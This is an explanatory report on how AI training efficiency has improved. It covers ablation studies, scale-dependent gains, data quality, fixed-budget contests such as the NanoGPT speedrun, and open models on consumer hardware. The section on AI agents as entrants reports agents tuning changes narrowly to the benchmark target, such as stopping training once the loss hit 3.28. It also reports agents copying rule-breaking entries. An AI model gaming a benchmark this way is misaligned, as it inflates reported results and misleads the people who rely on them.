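GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, are both transformers whose designs look fairly similar. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone produced that gain. Statistical estimates don't show where such gains came from, because published models differ in many ways at once. Researchers have therefore trained small models that differ in only one or two ways.

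### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a working model, retrain it, and measure how many times as much compute it needs to match the original's performance. That ratio is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. David Wu tested the parts of KataGo this way.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT applied the method to language models. They wanted to explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure based on the statistical estimate that compute needs halve about every eight months. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama 3.1 model.

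Most of the changes tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. One of the larger gains, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation from after each layer's main calculation to before it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Replacing a plain method of adjusting the parameters with a newer one, AdamW, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67. The choice among common schedules for shrinking the learning steps made a difference of under 5 per cent.

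Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of network with a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold saving. Some of the improvements presumably fix parts of the same problem, so multiplying published gains counts those parts twice.

The team did not test three other improvements because they are hard to test cleanly in models this small. Based on other papers, it estimated gains of about 2x from mixture of experts, up to 3x from better training text, and about 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including all three at full value raises the total gain to about 76x, which still leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

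### Two changes that save more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap with two changes that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

The bigger change is the move from LSTMs to transformers around 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. The team trained both kinds of network at several sizes and compared their excess loss, meaning the loss above a floor of about 1.9 that no model could beat on this text. To reach an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. None of the team's LSTMs reached an excess loss of 2.5, but its fitted curves put the factor there at 29. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

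The changes since 2017 showed no such pattern. When the team reverted four parts of the modern transformer to their early form, the older version needed more compute by roughly the same factor at every scale tested.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, so each would increase roughly tenfold. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after a model trained with it. Later researchers traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the test models.

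Gundlach's team used a published scaling law, rather than training models, to calculate how much extra compute the error requires. Under this law, the two rules perform almost equally well at 10¹⁹ operations. The Kaplan rule needs about 1.2 times as much compute at 10²⁰, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because exposing it took many expensive runs.

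The team then extrapolated its results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for the compute frontier in 2023. The total gain over an LSTM came to about 3,360-fold. Moving to transformers that follow the Kaplan rule contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction contributed 3.7. Everything else, including mixture of experts, contributed about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms:

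(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the gain. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule and then the Chinchilla rule, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether this is true.

### The gain as a function of compute

A short derivation shows why the saving grows. Suppose that excess loss falls with compute C as aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. By definition, if the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C / f(C), where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. Setting the two losses equal gives

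b × (C / f(C))^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

For LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a = 39.7 and α = 0.067. For transformers of the 2017 type, trained with the right balance of parameters and text, they estimate b = 74.9 and β = 0.089. The gain is then roughly 0.0008 × C^0.247, which gives these values:

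| Compute used by the LSTM | Compute the transformer needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 22 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 70 |
| 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 220 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly triples the gain, although both methods stay exactly the same.

The gain also depends on whether one fixes the LSTM's compute or the transformer's. With 1.3 × 10²² operations for the LSTM, the formula gives a gain of about 230. If the transformer has 1.3 × 10²² operations, an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of about 1,400. The second figure is close to the product of the team's factors of 352 and 3.7, so the 3,360-fold total seems to be based on the newer model's compute. It describes how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to match the models of 2023. Someone who had been training LSTMs with 1.3 × 10²² operations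 would have saved a much smaller factor of compute by switching.

### The choice of reference method

The gain grows with the transformer's compute, C, as C^(β/α − 1), or about C^0.33 with the values above. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gain over an LSTM would rise by about 60 per cent a year (4.1^0.33 ≈ 1.6), even without any algorithmic improvements after the transformer.

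Gundlach and colleagues estimate efficiency gains of 63 per cent a year for a series of increasingly large modern transformers with mixture of experts. When they compare the same series with transformers that lack mixture of experts, the rate of progress is zero, because they treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Both figures are valid, but a forecaster who applied the 63 per cent rate to a period of fixed compute would predict gains that come only from larger training runs. At a fixed budget, switching from LSTMs to transformers improves efficiency once and brings no further gains.

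*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the team's results as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The first figure matches a 76-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. The second looks high for the current version of the team's paper, since 3,360-fold over the same period is about 2.1-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out a problem for models of self-improving AI. In these models, capability often depends only on effective compute, so researchers can use the measured effect of extra compute to predict the effect of better algorithms. That inference fails if an algorithm's value depends on the amount of compute.

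The yearly rate implied by the gain at one fixed budget depends on the period chosen. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the first version of the Gundlach paper for a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 21,400-fold when compute grows as it did historically. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025, which gives a doubling about every 13 months. Over 2012 to 2023, the period of the statistical estimate, the same gain would be a doubling every 18 months.

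The first version of the paper does not make clear which reading is right. It gives the 21,400-fold total for 2017 to 2025 but uses 2012 to 2023 when comparing its results with the statistical estimate. Its discussion also gives a gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ operations. The curves in the current version imply about 160-fold if 10¹⁸ is the newer model's compute, and about 60-fold if it is the LSTM's.

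The starting date has such a large effect because most of the gain came in one step, with the transformer. Later improvements raised efficiency about 2.6-fold over the six years to 2023, which is a doubling about every four and a half years. This figure excludes the Chinchilla correction, which makes almost no difference at 10¹⁸ operations.

### Other methods that depend on scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already suggested that the transformer's advantage might grow with scale. They divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly in large training runs.

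Their evidence on the transformer comes from the 2017 paper that introduced it. On English-to-German translation, a small transformer outscored a group of older models working together, while using about 23 times less training compute. On English-to-French, a larger transformer about matched a similar group while using about 52 times less. The saving was greater in the comparison that used more compute, as one would expect if it grows with scale, but the two comparisons involve different target languages.

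Sanderson and colleagues then trained small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. A laboratory that tested ideas only at the smaller size would have rejected the compute-dependent methods.

Sanderson and colleagues class FlashAttention as a compute-independent method. It speeds up the transformer's calculations without reducing the number of operations, so a count of operations such as Gundlach's doesn't measure its benefit.

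Gundlach's team assumes that mixture of experts gives a constant gain of 2. Sanderson and colleagues consider the gain dependent on compute and estimate it at about 7, based on an experiment that compared models with and without mixture of experts at the same number of operations per token. In a small model, each expert may have too little capacity to specialise, and directing tokens to the right experts adds work.

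Forethought cites two further studies in which the gain from mixture of experts keeps growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ operations and the other a gain of 7 at 10²², so the estimates conflict. If the gain does grow with compute, the Gundlach paper understates how much of past progress depended on scale, and its example of zero progress relative to ordinary transformers would no longer hold.

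### The contribution of better data

All the models in Gundlach's experiments learned from samples of the same text collection, so the experiments could not measure the effect of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the data and the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models using combinations of recipe and text.

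The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to choose text likely to improve a model. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

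At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, or about 1.51-fold a year. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or about 1.24-fold a year. The recipe rate is fairly close to the rate of about 1.17-fold a year implied by Gundlach's 2.6-fold gain after the transformer, and to Byrnes's guess of about 1.3-fold, though Byrnes relied heavily on the Gundlach paper.

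Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes would give a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They base that finding on test scores at a single compute budget, with only one training run for each combination of recipe and data. Adding a separate effect for the recipe and for the data explained 88 per cent of the variation in those scores.

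The joint rate of 1.57 is close to the small-scale rate of 1.5 that Cunningham and colleagues take from the Gundlach paper, but largely by coincidence. Most of the gain in Gundlach's experiments came from replacing LSTMs, whereas Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and got most of their gain from data.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection from the middle of the period, did much worse than those trained on the 2019 data. The Pile includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, which may not help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The collections might have ranked differently on programming tests.

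Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models. Poor text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can learn from almost anything useful, and strict filtering may leave so little text that developers have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small scale but that it is best not to filter at all with enough compute. Improvements to models, however, may matter more at large scale. Patel and Han think many of them were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

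Still, Epoch AI's Ho notes in a 2026 article that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms explain this rise poorly, and Ho considers better data the more likely cause. Under a cap on compute, developers could keep improving their data without larger training runs, although filtering takes some compute that Patel and Han did not count. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrapes of the web, so better selection will eventually stop producing gains. Text written by experts or generated by AI models could add to the supply of data, but they did not test it.

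### From tiny models to the frontier

The 3,360-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI objected that the first version of the Gundlach paper used LSTMs trained with under 10¹⁷ operations to draw conclusions about training runs of up to 10²³. The current version includes somewhat larger LSTMs and makes its main comparison at 1.3 × 10²² operations, but that is still about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

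Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, with its loss at 10¹⁷ operations unchanged, the transformer's gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations would fall from about 1,400-fold to about 620-fold. The team's sensitivity analysis puts the total gain between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The upper end would exceed the statistical estimate, while the lower end would leave a factor of 45 unexplained.

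The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. In one early test, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduced an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, the team put the same effort into tuning the size of the learning steps for every kind of network, and it chose one-layer LSTMs because they did better than two-layer ones at both the smallest and largest sizes it tried.

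These problems affect the size of the extrapolated gain more than the finding that the gain grows with scale. The fitted curves give a gain of roughly 15-fold for the largest LSTMs the team trained, about double the 7.9-fold gain at smaller scale. Only the figures of 29-fold and above lie beyond the range of the experiments. The low total at small scale does not depend on extrapolation, but it covers only the improvements that the team tested or took from other papers.

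None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Patel and Han think much of the progress in the previous two years came from it. Forethought expects it to depend strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training has any successful behaviour to strengthen. In several studies, small models stopped improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. But no one has published a curve like the ones for LSTMs and transformers, and Forethought considers the evidence inconclusive.

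Such an experiment would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes after choices about data and earlier training, each of which could change the result. Its main benefit may be that models get better at problems unlike those they practised on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

### Research aimed at smaller runs

If past gains depended on scale, a limit on the size of training runs would be more effective than the usual estimates suggest. In discussing a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, Forethought assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run at the cap could then match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. With a yearly factor of 1.5, it could match only one that takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴. But the slower rate comes from experiments that used far less compute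 than the proposed cap, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Researchers might look for different methods if hardware were fixed. While computing budgets grow about fourfold a year, a company has reason to prefer methods that will work well in the next, larger run. The improvements in Gundlach's ablations come from that period, so their small effect at a fixed budget may be due to researchers having little need for such savings. Sanderson and colleagues argue that finding more compute-independent methods could keep AI improving under hardware limits. Their tests covered only known methods, so they can't show how many remain to be found. Contests to train a small model as quickly as possible provide better evidence because the entrants are looking for these savings.

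Forethought gives another reason past rates could be too low. It suggests that each increase in compute makes a new group of methods worthwhile, which researchers then explore over the following years. If compute stopped growing, the methods suited to the largest current runs would be the least explored. A cap at 10²⁶ operations might then leave far more to discover than one would expect from experiments at 10¹⁸, though nobody knows whether the newer groups offer as much as the older ones.

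Finding those methods would still take large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent improvement can look unimpressive in a small test, so limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering it. This matters most for methods that start to help just below the cap, since those that help only above it would be of no use while the cap lasted. A laboratory with enough compute for one training run of 10²⁶ operations has to test most of its ideas in runs hundreds or thousands of times smaller, where such a method might show no benefit or even do harm.

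## Contests run on a fixed machine or budget

In some AI contests, everyone trains a model on the same hardware or with the same time limit, so nobody can win by waiting for a bigger budget. Record-holders publish their code.

The best-documented contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, founded by Keller Jordan. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the project's page, the target matches the loss of a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model trained by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The chips, the source of the text and the target stay the same. Entrants may change the network, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's parameters after each batch of text) and the code that runs on the chips. The network may use only about 124 million parameters for each token.

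| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds |

The 2025 times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The June 2026 time comes from Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which describes results from the company's automated research system.

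Training became about 35 times faster in 25 months, so the time halved every five months on average. But it became 15 times faster in the first eight months alone. From January 2025 to June 2026, it sped up only about 2.3-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

METR's (2026) analysis of the first 77 records explains the difference. Nearly all of the first 20 records used ideas other researchers had already published. From January 2025, a third of the records used ideas entrants had invented for the speedrun. The early pace therefore came mostly from applying known methods, and the later pace is better evidence of how fast people find new ones.

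### How entrants cut the time

The most influential change was Muon, an optimiser that appeared in the third record. An optimiser's proposed change to one layer of a network is a large table of numbers, or matrix. A few patterns in the matrix are usually much stronger than the others, so the network learns mainly along those. Muon brings all the patterns to roughly the same strength. Separating them would take too long, so it repeatedly applies a formula to the whole matrix that changes each pattern's strength s as follows:

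s → 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

These coefficients appear in code published with Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. After five rounds, a pattern of strength 0.1 reaches 0.71 and one of strength 0.01 reaches 0.70. The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Developers later used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

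Another large gain came from FlexAttention, a feature of the PyTorch library. A transformer does a lot of calculation to compare each token with all the earlier ones. FlexAttention lets programmers restrict which earlier tokens each token is compared with, without slowing the chips down. Adopting it made training 30 per cent faster, according to METR, though the entrant had mainly switched to software that someone else wrote.

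Entrants also changed the network itself. They added shortcuts that carry the output of early layers directly to later ones. In 2026, one entrant added a lookup table for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which gives the network information about common pairs without several layers of calculation. Doing the network's final step with 8-bit numbers also saved time.

Together, these changes let the model learn from much less text. According to an earlier version of the project's notes, copied on Trendshift, the record run at the time used 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's program.

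### Gundlach's estimate of the yearly rate

Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT experiments on small language models, used the speedrun as a separate check on them. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, he estimates that training efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, with data and model size held constant.

This is much slower than the speedrun's pace because Gundlach spreads the speedrun's roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, treating Karpathy's 2024 program as a stand-in for 2019 methods. That seems reasonable for the early records, since many of the ideas behind them were published between 2019 and 2024. Spreading the same gain over the contest's two years would count several years of other people's research as two years of progress.

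Gundlach also used AI models to estimate how many operations each record took. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Running operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, but Karpathy's program was already well optimised for its chips, so less of that kind of gain remained.

The speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year is very close to the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach gets by spreading the MIT experiments' 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023. The two estimates agree less than these rates suggest, because much of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some improvements and that some of the speedrun's tricks work only in the speedrun.

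The methods also work on somewhat larger models. Tests in the speedrun's records compare networks of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the gains look similar, though slightly bigger for the smaller network. None of the methods showed the strong dependence on scale that the MIT team found for the transformer. But a 12-fold range in model size is narrow compared with the gap to a leading laboratory's models, and Jordan has said some of the speedrun's changes are unlikely to scale.

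Some of the improvements may suit only one model size. A learning rate or batch size that is ideal for a model with 124 million parameters may be wrong for smaller and larger ones. Such tuning is still progress for someone who only wants to train that model, but it doesn't improve training methods in general.

### Four totals for progress since GPT-2

Published totals range from 30-fold to 700-fold because they count different things:

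| Total gain | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 30-fold | 2024–2026 | Faster training in the speedrun on the same chips |
| About 300-fold | 2019–2026 | The speedrun gain and a tenfold gain from better data and better use of it |
| About 600-fold | 2019–2026 | The lower dollar cost of matching the largest GPT-2 model, including cheaper hardware |
| About 700-fold | 2019–2026 | Faster training to GPT-2's loss on fixed hardware, including better use of the chips |

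The tenfold gain from data is Gundlach's estimate. Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 model matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, after fewer than 10 billion tokens, while the original had probably processed about 100 billion. For the largest GPT-2 model, the saving was only three- to fourfold. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, whereas Karpathy used each text once. Gundlach guesses that better text alone would account for a factor of 2 to 4. Karpathy's text may also have been unusually good preparation for HellaSwag.

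The 700-fold figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who use it as a simple example of algorithmic progress. METR attributes an estimate of 707-fold to Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the paper. Whitfill's rate for savings in operations is close to Gundlach's, at roughly 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. Faster execution of the operations would then have to account for the remaining factor of 17 to 26.

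Gundlach finds a much smaller factor. Training the largest GPT-2 model cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced the model for $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10 and fewer operations for about 3, which leaves a little over 2 for using the chips better. The inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four. The two estimates may also treat low-precision numbers differently. Gundlach compares chips at their peak speeds, which they reach only with low-precision numbers, so some of the benefit of low precision counts as better hardware. If the 2019 code were rerun on a modern chip, all of that benefit would count as better software.

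For someone with a fixed machine, the 700-fold figure is the most relevant because it measures time. But part of that gain cannot be repeated because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already runs a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Reducing the number of operations has no such obvious limit.

### Contests with other limits

OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf in spring 2026. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a language model, which had to fit into 16 megabytes together with its training code. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed 2,037 submissions. The starting program scored 1.2244, and by May the best score was under 1.10, according to CodeSOTA's *Getting started with Parameter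 Golf*.

The size limit led to different methods from those in the speedrun. About 8 million parameters fit into 16 megabytes at 16 bits each, and about 21 million fit at 6 bits each. Several entries highlighted in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* therefore stored the parameters less precisely while losing as little accuracy as possible. Another entry reused some layers, which makes a network deeper without making the file bigger.

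One entry kept training during the test. After scoring each piece of text, the model updated itself on that text before moving to the next. The rules permitted this because the model never saw text before predicting it, and they allowed another ten minutes for evaluation. The extra compute used during evaluation improved the score, so the result doesn't reflect better training alone.

Karpathy's nanochat project keeps a record table for a larger model. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 model on a collection of 22 tests. In January 2026, this took 3.04 hours. In a post that Willison (2026) reprinted, Karpathy says many of the latest improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun. This is further evidence that those improvements work in models with more than 124 million parameters.

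By early February, the time was down to 2.76 hours. The last step was doubling the batch size, which gave a gain of 5.2 per cent, according to a guide on Mintlify. The old size suited a 12-layer network but not the record model, which had 26 layers.

AlgoPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, makes such tuning less useful. Entrants may change only the training algorithm, and the organisers time it on a fixed machine across several tasks, including image recognition and translation. Distributed Shampoo, a method related to Muon, won the first round in 2024, training 28 per cent faster than a well-tuned standard method. The best algorithm that needed no separate tuning for each task was 8 per cent faster than its baseline. These gains are modest compared with the speedrun's, but they come from a single round, and each method had to work on very different problems.

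Two prizes on the data science site Kaggle instead limit the compute used to run each entry. Entries to the ARC Prize, which uses visual puzzles, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize run offline on Kaggle's machines for a limited number of hours. The best score on the original ARC puzzles rose from about 20 per cent in Kaggle's 2020 contest to 55.5 per cent in 2024. The 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on a harder set of puzzles. In the mathematics contest, the winners solved 29 of 50 problems in 2024 and 34 of 50 harder ones in 2025.

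Neither contest gives a clean yearly rate of progress, because the organisers have changed the problems and the machines. Entrants may also start from models trained elsewhere. Both mathematics winners built on openly released Chinese models, whose developers had used far more compute than Kaggle provides. Better results on Kaggle's machines therefore came partly from growth in training compute.

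### AI agents as entrants

By March 2026, AI agents shared credit with humans for four of the speedrun's 77 records. METR rated the ideas in those four records as shallow to moderate and found that all of them adapted or imported existing work, but many recent human records were similar. One agent did notice that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. In June, Recursive's system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

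A study by METR (July 2026) gives a better idea of what agents could do alone. Six models each started from a training record of about 86 seconds and had up to $10,000 and five days to improve on it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests.

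METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought a gain of about 4 per cent. METR thinks its setup wasted compute, because the agents had 32 chips available the whole time and experiments made up most of the cost.

Some of the agents' changes were also tuned to the target. Opus 4.8 made training stop as soon as the loss reached 3.28, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of it. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected both as too brittle. Changes the maintainer would have accepted accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs" and as less useful for other models.

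Agents did better on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on the problem, and one set a record of 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents relied on methods that people were publishing at the same time. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they could not beat the baseline.

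In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, which people had by then cut to 2,600. GPT-5.5 got to 3,234 steps, closing 8 per cent of that gap. Anthropic's newer Fable 5 got to 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82 per cent. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Most of the models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully and returned to ideas that had failed earlier. Some models may have reproduced methods from their training data.

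In Parameter Golf, the vast majority of entrants said they used coding agents. A count of records credited to AI would therefore miss most of the agents' involvement. OpenAI reports that the agents made good ideas spread quickly, but also invalid ones, because agents copied high-scoring entries that broke the rules.

Karpathy's autoresearch project is a contest built for agents. An agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes on one chip, keeps the change if the score improves, and then tries again (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, *autoresearch*, 2026). In a public version, dozens of people and hundreds of agents brought the score down to 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's system reached 0.9109, and could match Karpathy's original overnight result in about 1.3 times less training time than the best public solution.

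### Outside ideas and search compute

The speedrun fixes the compute for each training run, but entrants can use ideas from anywhere. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and only 1.6 to those invented in the speedrun, including Muon. Invented ideas supplied about 14 per cent of the progress, measured in doublings. Some of the imported and adapted ideas came from organisations with far more compute. For example, the lookup table for token pairs drew partly on work by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

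The rules don't limit the compute used to search for a record either. Human entrants have used fairly little. Two people who together set about 30 per cent of the records told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total. They usually tested ideas on a single chip and spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One said that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

METR estimates that the first 82 records took about 1,650 hours of human work, not counting the research behind ideas that came from outside the contest. The work needed for each 1 per cent gain stayed roughly constant as the record time fell from three minutes to one and a half, but METR doubts that this would continue over a wider range.

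Agents have used much more compute. Prime Intellect's two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using around 14,000 chip-hours. At the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy gives for an H100, the two human contributors could each have bought only 1,000 to 1,300 hours. Parameter Golf did not restrict the hardware used for development, according to Mintlify, and entrants could apply for a share of $1 million in donated compute. At $3 per chip-hour, the full $1 million would pay for about 250,000 ten-minute training runs on eight chips.

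The human speedrunners found many improvements with little research compute of their own, which makes them a useful contrast to Fishtest, the volunteer network on which Stockfish's developers test their changes. They could do this partly because a complete training run took only minutes, so they could test every idea at full size, which a leading laboratory cannot do.

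## What the same computer can run from year to year

Many AI companies publish the parameters of some of their models, so anyone whose computer has enough memory can run these "open-weight" models at home. Someone who bought a powerful gaming computer in 2023 has since been able to download better and better models for it. The computer limits the compute available to run a model, but not the compute developers use to train it.

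### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind. The small models matched what the best models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer estimate for a single card, but reports that since January 2026, open models of any size have lagged by an average of four months.

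The card did change during the period. A card's memory determines which models fit on it, and developers often shrink a model by storing each parameter in about half a byte. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, can hold about 27 billion parameters with room left for the text the model is processing. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, holds about 40 billion.

Epoch's data include enough small models that the comparison can use the older card throughout. The table shows the best of these models at several dates, with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index.

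| Release | Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 2 |
| April 2024 | Phi 3 Medium | 14 billion | 13 |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 20 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 15 billion | 28 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 14B) | 15 billion | 38 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 14B | 15 billion | 45 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20B | 22 billion | 49 |

The last of these slightly outscored GPT-4.1, a commercial model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss-20B, scored 69.

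On LM Arena, the best models that can run on a consumer graphics card gained about 125 Elo points a year, including the gain from the bigger card, while frontier models gained 80. With a 125-point lead, people would prefer the newer small model to the previous year's about 67 per cent of the time.

The true lag may be longer than these figures, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post covering open models of all sizes, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

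### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how many parameters a model needs for a given level of performance. They trained small reference models of several sizes and used them to estimate how test scores rise with size. They then defined a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N

where N is the model's number of parameters and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 4 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

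Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study, which covers 51 models up to April 2025, puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year.

Much of this improvement came from additional training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to more and better training data, and training on more data takes more compute. Llama 1, from February 2023, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which takes about 11 times as much compute for a model of the same size. The density formula assumes that every reference model was trained on one trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it for longer.

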